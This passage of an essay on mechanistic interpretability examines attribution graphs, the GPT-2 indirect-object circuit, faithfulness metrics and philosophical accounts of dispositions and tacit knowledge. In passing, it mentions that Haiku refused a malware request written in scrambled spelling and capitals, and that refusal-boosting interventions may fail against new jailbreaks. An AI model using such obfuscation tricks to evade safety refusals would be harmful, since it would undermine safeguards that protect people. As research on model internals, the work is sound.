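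| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas in every swap, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't be the whole explanation. The swaps don't show how much that link contributes when the model runs without intervention, because a strong enough injection could override it.

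The swaps are also better evidence than the inhibition tests. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran similar experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Interfering with the features they had labelled removed the original capital from the answer in 93% of cases, and interfering with the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers removed it in 83%. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from giving its original answer, but interfering with random features very rarely made it give the capital the experimenters were aiming for.

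### A cause of the answer, or a part of answering

The same graph and experiments give two kinds of explanation, depending on the question. If the question is why the model produced "Austin", the explanation is etiological, because the activity of the Texas features came before the output and helped to cause it. In Krickel's scheme, this is an "output" explanation. If the question is what the model did in completing the sentence, the explanation is constitutive, because the thing to explain is the whole run from prompt to output, and the activity of the Texas features is one of its steps.

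Some of Lindsey and colleagues' claims, such as that Texas features raise the probability of "Austin", require only the etiological reading. But their main claim about this example is that the model "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside the shortcut. Someone who thinks the model merely recalled a memorised sentence would agree about the output but disagree about the steps that led to it. The main claim is therefore about which steps made up the run, so it requires the constitutive reading.

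That reading requires stronger evidence. The experiments come close to meeting the test that Craver, Glennan and Povich proposed, since changing the city changes which state's features are active, and changing those features changes the capital the model names. But the test also requires the experimenter to set the features to values that an input can produce. No input gives a feature a negative activation, so inhibition this strong doesn't qualify. The injected features also seem to have been two or eight times as active as on the prompts they came from. The experiments show that the Texas features can control the answer, but only make it likely that they did so at their ordinary strength.

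The graph also describes steps in the replacement model, which may differ from the steps in the original model. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model has to complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which write directly to later layers. It also hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model has that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents the steps of the run, even if it correctly shows that Copenhagen features caused the answer.

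Ameisen and colleagues tested how common such differences are by making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction). The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. They matter a great deal for a constitutive claim about a long chain of steps, but less for an etiological claim about the output, which researchers can check by intervening on the original model alone.

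An attribution graph also leaves out whatever happened in the run without affecting the chosen token. For example, a model given a report that quotes an insult might represent the insult as toxic and still continue with a harmless word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace graphs back from an internal concept instead. They train a probe, which scores how strongly the model's activations at some layer point in a direction associated with a concept such as toxic language, and then trace which features produced that score.

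Palit and colleagues drew both kinds of graph for the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The two sets of features were less separate in their effects for truthfulness, where removing the features that appeared only in the truthfulness graph changed the token on a quarter of the prompts. A graph traced from "Austin" can therefore be a constitutive explanation of the model's *answering the question*, but not of everything the model did with the prompt.

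### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from among the successes and call them a biased sample. They say that even in those cases they have captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error terms, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%. The problem gets worse with unusual text. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

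Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show the interesting part, why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, at least, certain attention heads look for what followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B next to 1945 but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way of breaking down attention too, in an update on their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

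The graphs also leave out inactive features. When someone asks Haiku a question, features that promote saying it can't answer are active by default. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Jordan has to mention that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they had to look at a second input to learn what mattered in the first.

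### What one graph implies about other inputs

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. The Dallas graph, with its experiments, is good evidence that Haiku can get from a city to a capital by way of the state, and that it did so at least once. The graph doesn't show that Haiku finds Sacramento by way of California when the prompt mentions Oakland, and they had to draw another graph to show that.

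The swaps go somewhat further, because they show what the later part of the network would do if the earlier part had supplied a different place. Naming the capital of whatever place the features represent is a small part of a disposition, and the evidence for it is five swaps, all made in the same sentence. They don't show that a differently worded question would activate the same features, or that the attention heads would then carry the information to the right position.

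Some of the information in a graph does carry over to other inputs. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so part of the connection between two features is also the same. In the attention head example, that part is 0.5 wherever the two features occur together. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight, and hoped to use virtual weights to describe how features interact across all inputs.

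Ameisen and colleagues found most virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features write to and read from the same lists of numbers, so almost any two have some virtual weight between them, even if they are never active together. The researchers call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes naming a game, many had no clear relation to games. Virtual weights also omit any influence that passes through attention.

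Their partial remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together in a large body of text:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a(s) × a(t)) ÷ (average of a(t))

The list for the game feature then made much more sense. But if s and t are never active together in that text, their adjusted weight is zero, however large V is. This removes interference, but also any connection that would matter only on an unfamiliar kind of input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) contains a similar objection, that the adjusted weights can differ a lot from the original ones and depend on the dataset. The adjustment also tends to remove connections through which one feature reliably suppresses another. For example, the "can't answer" features are inactive when the model recognises a name, so the connections that keep them inactive tend to be lost. The weights were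 easier to read when the researchers kept only the features active on a narrow task, such as adding two numbers.

### Merging graphs across prompts

Another approach is to draw many graphs and look for what they share. Overlaying the graphs can miss this, because the same concept may be spread over different features in different runs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the transcoder got larger. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

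Birardi and Paulo deal with this by grouping features by role. They test each feature in a graph on four or five short prompts and note where it is most active. Fixed rules then assign it a role and a name, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and features with the same role and name form a group. On Gemma 2 2B, this method sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. A hand-labelled graph of the same prompt used 21 features in five groups.

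They then extended the Dallas experiment to all 50 states and tried to switch the model's answer from each state's capital to each of the others. They succeeded in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% using random features and 4.2% using the features that had the most influence in the graphs. They also let attention change, which makes a success stronger evidence than in the Anthropic experiments. However, for each swap they counted the best result from several combinations of features and several strengths. With one standard setting for every swap, the rate was 31.4%. The best-case rate was 77.8% for questions about which author created a character, but only 18.9% for painters' first names.

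This is much better evidence of a general mechanism than one graph is, at least for state capitals in this model. On average, though, the graphs for two states shared only 46.5% of the features found in either. The overlap was greater in early layers than in late ones, where the model settles on a particular answer.

The Dallas and Oakland graphs were more alike than most pairs. They shared 119 features with the same role and label, which accounted for about half of each graph's influence. Another 29 features appeared in both graphs under different labels. Fifteen of these were labeled "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other, so they presumably promote state capitals in general. So a label that fits what a feature does in one run can be too narrow to describe what it is disposed to do.

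Other researchers have worked on making graphs quicker to produce and read. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for drawing them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, though its pipeline ignores where in the network and the prompt each feature occurs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take in images, and again freezes attention at its values for the given prompt. None of these changes makes a single graph more general.

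*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) compares graphs of the same prompt before and after an edit to the model's weights, looking for features that appear or disappear. For example, one edit makes Gemma 2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Because the edit changes what the model is disposed to say, the comparison shows which parts of a run change along with a disposition. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in an average graph counted as newly active, but only 14% had an increase in activity larger than 99% of the changes on related prompts about unedited facts.

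The selected features had some effect on the answer. When Friedman and Song activated the top 5% of them in the unedited model, the score of the new answer rose by 10 points, compared with 5.9 for an equal number of features chosen by influence alone. Their selection was no better than influence at suppressing the old answer. They also released a tool that pools a feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but did not evaluate it. One weakness of the comparison is that the transcoder, released by other researchers, imitates the original model and not the edited one. After an edit, it accounted for about as much of the processing of other facts as before, but much less of the processing of the edited fact and its rephrasings, so the graphs are least reliable for the disposition that the edit changed.

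## Does a circuit found on a set of prompts explain behaviour on others?

An attribution graph starts from one prompt, but researchers find most circuits using many prompts and name each circuit after a task, such as verb agreement or arithmetic. The evidence for a circuit is usually an average score over sentences that follow a few patterns, although naming it after the task implies that it explains how the model does the task in general.

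### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers start with a template, a sentence with blanks for words such as names or nouns. A template for verb agreement might be "The [noun] on the [noun]", which stops just before the verb. They fill in the blanks to make as many prompts as they want. They also need a contrast set of similar prompts that call for a different answer or lack the information needed to answer. For example, "The books on the table" can serve as the contrast for "The book on the table". Finally, they need a metric, commonly the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one, before the model turns scores into probabilities.

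To find the circuit, researchers replace each connection's activation, one at a time, with its activation from the contrast prompt. They average the resulting change in the metric over all the prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. This takes too long in a large model, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes slightly.

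To score the circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a normalised faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric averaged over the prompts, N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 if it does as well as the full network. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does.

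Suppose that researchers test a circuit on four prompts, and that the fully ablated network favours neither word, so m(∅) is 0.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full network | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit as a share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| B | 4 | 5 | 125% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 2 | −1 | −50% |
| Average | 3 | 2.75 | 92% |

The faithfulness score is 2.75 ÷ 3, or about 92%, but it is this high only because the errors cancel out. The circuit's output isn't close to the network's on any of the prompts, and on prompt D the circuit ranks the wrong word above the right one. Averaging the four percentages, instead of dividing one average by the other, would give 69%.

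### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

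Their contrast set used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over this set. They looked first for heads that affected the model's output directly, then for heads that affected those, and found 26 heads in seven groups.

Three of the groups are mainly responsible for the output. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit therefore seems to follow a simple algorithm: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

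Two of the other four groups, previous-token heads and induction heads, together detect the repetition in another way. Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Backup name-mover heads take over the copying if researchers remove the ordinary name movers.

With the other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues did not think this was enough. If a model contains two copies of a circuit, an explanation that mentions only one of them can get a perfect score. They therefore also tested for completeness, by removing the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model and comparing what was left:

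incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the model and K is the set of heads removed. The score should be small for every choice of K. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups gave small scores. But a search for the worst sets, which built each one up head by head, found some with a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's average logit difference in favour of the right name.

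They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads. It came within about 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit did, so a comparison based only on faithfulness would have favoured it. But it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the 87% depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. For example, ablating connections instead of whole heads gave a typical score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

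Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme scores usually come from dividing by a very small number, so they can reflect a small gap between the model and the circuit. If the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1.1, the score is 1,100%, but the gap is only 1, half the gap on prompt A in the table above, where the score is 150%. They call the variation between prompts "largely benign", but that description doesn't fit cases like prompt D, where the gap is 3 and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

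Miller and colleagues also point out that the method of ablation partly determines what task the circuit is for. Replacing a head's output with its average over the contrast set keeps the information those sentences share, including that a name comes next. The circuit can therefore explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" once it is about to give a name, but it may leave out the parts that make the model give a name at all. Researchers who want those parts too could set activations to zero instead, which also removes the shared information. Ylikoski's advice to phrase explanatory questions as contrasts applies here, because the contrast set determines the contrast whether or not the researchers mention it.

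### What happened when the prompts changed

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict how the model would handle a new kind of sentence. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the circuit, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about it.

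If the simple algorithm removes every name that occurs twice, it has no answer left when both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both the model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each of three forms.

| Prompt form | Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
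|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakened with each extra mention, but the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" on about 89% of the DoubleIO prompts. The isolated circuit did about as well with three mentions as with one. Extra mentions therefore hurt the model's performance less than the algorithm predicts, but more than the isolated circuit predicts.

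The circuit did so well because researchers test a circuit by ablating every connection outside it. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but from no other word. The test therefore ablates the connections from the second "Mary", and the isolated circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated. It suppresses "John", as usual, and gets the right answer. In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject.

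Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for new circuits on the new prompts. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The DoubleIO circuit also had 10 connections from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit had those plus 10 from the third. By their count, the original circuit overlaps with the new ones by 92% and 85%. The new circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.77 and 0.78. They concluded that the original circuit "generalizes surprisingly well".

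The original circuit does explain which heads the model uses on the new prompts, which is informative because the model could have used entirely different ones. But the original account was wrong about what those heads would do on other inputs, so it did not fully explain the model's disposition. It left out the connections through which a second "Mary" would have an effect, and it did not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that this choice depends partly on a head in layer 2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first in the prompt. The model did better when that name was "Mary".

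A circuit can also fail on prompts in the standard format. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched such prompts for those on which a circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 contrast prompts. This test was harsher than usual because the contrast prompt could differ in object and place as well as names. For the indirect-object circuit, many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The prompts used only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse with other objects.

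They had better results with another circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's.

### One behaviour, many circuits

More than one circuit might match the model on every prompt. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

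They tested every possible circuit in this network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it might be running. More than one algorithm can compute XOR, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried only two algorithms, yet 159 ways of locating them in the network scored 100% on the interchange test that Geiger and colleagues use, including some for each algorithm.

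As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of rival circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some rival circuits may differ only trivially. Suppose a network detects whether x is nonzero by adding two copies of h1 and two copies of h2, then returning 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Nine circuits contain at least one copy of each unit, and all of them give the right answer for every x. They hardly differ, because "one copy of each is enough" describes them all. The rival circuits for XOR are harder to reconcile, since some of them imply different algorithms for the same network.

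These results make it hard to call a circuit "the" basis of a disposition. However many circuits pass the tests, the network's disposition to compute XOR has a basis in its weights and their arrangement. But the tests don't single out one part of the network as the basis. Each of the 85 circuits is causally sufficient for the right output when it runs alone, as Prior, Pargetter and Jackson require of a basis, but that doesn't show which of them produces the output when the network is intact.

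One reply is that several descriptions of the same network may all be correct. Méloux and colleagues discuss this themselves and compare it to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different terms but make the same predictions. People who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Williams and colleagues would probably agree, since they doubt that a network has "One True Decomposition".

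The reply works as long as the descriptions agree about everything we want to know, but they may differ about dispositions. The rival circuits for XOR only had to match the network on inputs close to 0 and 1, so their predictions for an input of 7 could differ. They can also differ about which units someone would have to remove to destroy the network's ability to compute XOR. Experiments can settle both questions, so rivals that give different answers can't all be right.

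### Variation in larger models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions and compare the circuits they find. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, and the circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. In one Llama model, changing two settings of the search produced a circuit whose overlap with a reference circuit was only 0.09. Some of the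 variation may come from using too few prompts or from approximating the effects of each connection, so Méloux and colleagues don't take it as proof that many circuits are equally good.

Wu and colleagues developed a search method whose results vary less from sample to sample, but the circuits it finds still differ between templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for indirect objects also cluster by prompt format. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues think a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. In one example, they patched a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely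 in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

If they are right, "verb agreement" in GPT-2 small may be several dispositions, each with its own triggers and basis, which we group together because they fall under one category in English grammar.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution about this conclusion. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for common and rare words overlapped slightly less than circuits for equally common words (0.366 versus 0.385 in the largest model).

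However, the connections that appeared only for one range of word frequencies were not specialised for it. When added to a core that all the circuits shared, they helped with words outside that range 81% to 97% as much as with words inside it. Connections common to most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models that used different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that each search picked one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

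The two studies are compatible, because Wu and colleagues changed the form of the sentences and Makou and colleagues changed only the words. But Wu and colleagues inferred different circuits mainly from low overlap, which Makou and colleagues show can be misleading. A more direct test is to find a circuit on one template and run it on prompts from another. It is also unclear how much phrasing matters in general. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard paraphrased their prompts, the average overlap was 0.80, higher than when they resampled the prompts. The overlap may have been high because they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt.

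Even if the model uses the same mechanism throughout, a circuit found on some prompts may not transfer well to others. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Accuracy also depends on what researchers count as the circuit. Some keep every outgoing connection of any part that has at least one connection selected by the search. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

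*MIB* tests search methods on models as large as Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). Its four tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues score each method on circuits of many sizes, using two measures based on the curve of the faithfulness score f against circuit size. The area under the curve rewards circuits that do well at the task, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the model. The original indirect-object circuit, which scored 2.586 on TripleIO prompts, would do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second. Explaining what the model does, including its mistakes, requires the second measure.

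The best-performing methods either estimated each component's effect or learned which components to leave out. The benchmark's private test set for indirect objects contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A method that scores well has therefore found circuits that work for new words, but the sentences are of the same general kind, so the test wouldn't reveal a failure like the one Nainani and colleagues found.

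### From sampled episodes to a disposition

When researchers say that a circuit explains how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, they could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Inputs it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An average over sampled episodes | The prompts that someone ran | On these prompts, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference |
| A regularity | Every input of some kind that the model ever receives | Whenever the model completes such a sentence, these heads supply the name |
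| A disposition | Every input of that kind, including those it never receives | These heads would supply the name in any such sentence |

The average doesn't even establish a regularity within the sample, because errors can cancel out. A regularity might also hold only because of which inputs happen to occur. If nobody had ever given GPT-2 small a sentence with a second "Mary", the isolated circuit might have matched the model on every input it ever received, but it would still have misrepresented what the model was disposed to do.

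*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort out which claims an experiment can support. The lowest level covers claims that two things go together, the middle level covers claims about the effects of an intervention, and the top level covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Ablating a circuit and averaging over prompts supports a middle-level claim, that this ablation changes this metric on average over these prompts. It doesn't show that the circuit is the only part of the model responsible, that the same change would have the same effect on a given prompt, or that the effect carries over to new inputs. For example, an intervention that makes a model refuse more of the harmful requests in a test set may still fail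 against a new "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals.

Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about particular cases are largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for specific changes, such as setting h1 to zero, because a researcher can run the network again on the same input with that change. Their view is more plausible for claims about concepts, because nobody can be sure that changing some activations alters the sentiment of a text without also altering its topic.

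*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes explicit that a circuit's score is an average over a chosen population of tests. If researchers specify that population and sample from it at random, they can draw conclusions about tests they never ran. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 random prompts are enough to set a limit on a circuit's error and be 95% confident that the error stays within that limit for at least 99% of the population.

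This is evidence about a disposition, because Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions depends on a proportion of situations, and a random sample is a good way to estimate a proportion. However, the remaining 1% could include every sentence about a necklace. The limit also applies only to the population the researchers sampled. Random sentences are easy to draw from 15 templates, but nobody knows how to draw them from all the sentences in which one person gives something to another.

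To test an explanation beyond the templates, researchers have to predict what the model will do with other kinds of sentence, preferably ones that could prove the explanation wrong. The doubled names were a good test of this sort. An explanation that passes several such tests on very different sentences is less likely to fit only the templates. If it fails, researchers can restrict their claim, for instance to sentences in which only one name occurs twice.

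Wu and colleagues suggest restricting it differently, by defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. The circuit would then cover the whole task by definition. This would help with prediction only if people could tell whether a new sentence belonged to the task before tracing its circuit, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet.

Researchers can also test what the individual parts of a circuit are disposed to do, without proving from the weights how it behaves on every input. Wang and colleagues used the weights of the name-mover heads to calculate what each would write to the output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they gave the model sequences of random words, the duplicate-token heads still attended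 to earlier occurrences of the same word.

The test with random words was a better guide to how the model handles doubled names than the circuit's 87% score. It suggests that the duplicate-token heads respond to any repeated word. If so, they should respond to a second "Mary" as well as a second "John". They did in the full model, although the isolated circuit lacked the connection they needed to do so.

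## When does one internal cause explain a whole pattern of behaviour?

If the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small respond to any repeated word, that fact helps explain how the model would handle countless sentences, including ones nobody has written. But a network could also get many sentences right with a separate cause for each. Philosophers of language discussed this difference long before anyone looked for circuits in language models, because most speakers of a language can't state its rules.

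### Knowing a rule and conforming to it

In the 1960s Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, which guides what they say even though they can't put it into words. W. V. Quine replied that many sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says. If the speaker consults none of them, it is unclear what could make one set the one that guides the speaker, since the others fit just as well.

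Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses this problem in neural networks. She imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might sort them by ear shape (pointy or floppy) or by pupil shape (slitted or round). If every cat in the pictures has both pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network's answers fit both rules.

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using an invented language with 100 sentences. Each sentence joins one of ten names to one of ten predicates. For example, "a" refers to John and "F" means bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another lists the meanings of the 20 words and adds a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so anyone who understands the language conforms to both.

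For Evans, tacitly knowing what "a" means is being disposed to take any sentence containing "a" to be about John. He also required that a single state of the speaker be part of the causal explanation of every manifestation of this disposition. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, points out that, on this view, a good theory of meaning has to fit the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that constitute the speaker's dispositions. Which theory a speaker tacitly knows is then a matter of fact, even though what the speaker says may not reveal it.

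Learning and forgetting can reveal whether one internal cause explains a whole pattern of behaviour. Suppose a language has 100 sentences, ten of which contain the name "a". If a speaker has one internal state for "a", damage to that state would make them lose all ten, whereas a speaker who had memorised the 100 sentences could lose them one at a time. A speaker who had learned "a" from some sentences and "G" from others could also understand "Ga" on first hearing it, but the memoriser would have to learn it separately.

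Martin Davies turned this into a condition that also applies to machines. He calls processing causally systematic relative to a pattern if the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the input-output pairs that share the pattern. The same processing can be systematic relative to one pattern but not another. Suppose a speaker of Evans's language has ten copies of the rule for combining names with predicates, one for each predicate. Changing one copy would affect the ten sentences that contain its predicate, whereas changing a single shared rule would affect all 100.

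Evans and Davies were explaining dispositions rather than episodes. The state that underlies a speaker's grasp of "a" persists while the speaker is asleep. Kaiser and Krickel would therefore deny that this state is a mechanism, but it could still be the basis of the disposition.

### The same outputs from different causes

The absolute-value network adds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Another network gets the same results from one hidden unit and a direct connection from the input to the output:

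output = 2·ReLU(x) − x

When x is 3, the hidden unit contributes 6 and the direct path contributes −3, for a total of 3. When x is −3, the hidden unit contributes 0 and the direct path contributes 3. The two networks give the same output for every x, so we can't tell them apart just by feeding in numbers and reading the outputs, but we can by removing their parts.

| Network | Part removed | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
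|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | None | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | h1, which computes ReLU(x) | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | h2, which computes ReLU(−x) | 3 | 0 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − x | None | 3 | 3 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − x | Hidden unit | −3 | 3 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − x | Direct path | 6 | 0 |

In the original network, h1 is a causal common factor for the pattern "the network returns positive numbers unchanged", and h2 is one for "the network returns negative numbers with the sign reversed". Neither unit contributes to both patterns. In the network with the direct path, removing that path changes the output for every x except zero, so the path comes closer to being a common factor for the whole pattern.

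Even so, a part can contribute to every case of a pattern without explaining the whole pattern. On its own, the direct path reverses the sign of every number, which is wrong when x is positive, so the hidden unit has to correct the output. An explanation of why the network returns absolute values therefore has to include both the direct path and the hidden unit.

Common factors can also be too easy to find. In both networks, the output unit and the network as a whole take part in every calculation. Budding therefore adds the condition that a common factor for one type of input-output pair should not be involved in pairs of other types. This excludes the last layer of a language model, for example, because that layer is involved in everything the model writes. The condition helps less with the absolute-value networks, which only do one thing.

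Memorised pairs are different from either network. If x can only be a whole number from −10 to 10, a table of 21 stored answers is enough. Changing the answer stored for −3 leaves the other 20 as they were, and the table has no answer for 11. All 21 answers fit one pattern because whoever filled in the table knew how to work out absolute values, or copied the answers from someone who did. So the table's history explains the pattern, but no common factor in the table produces the answers.

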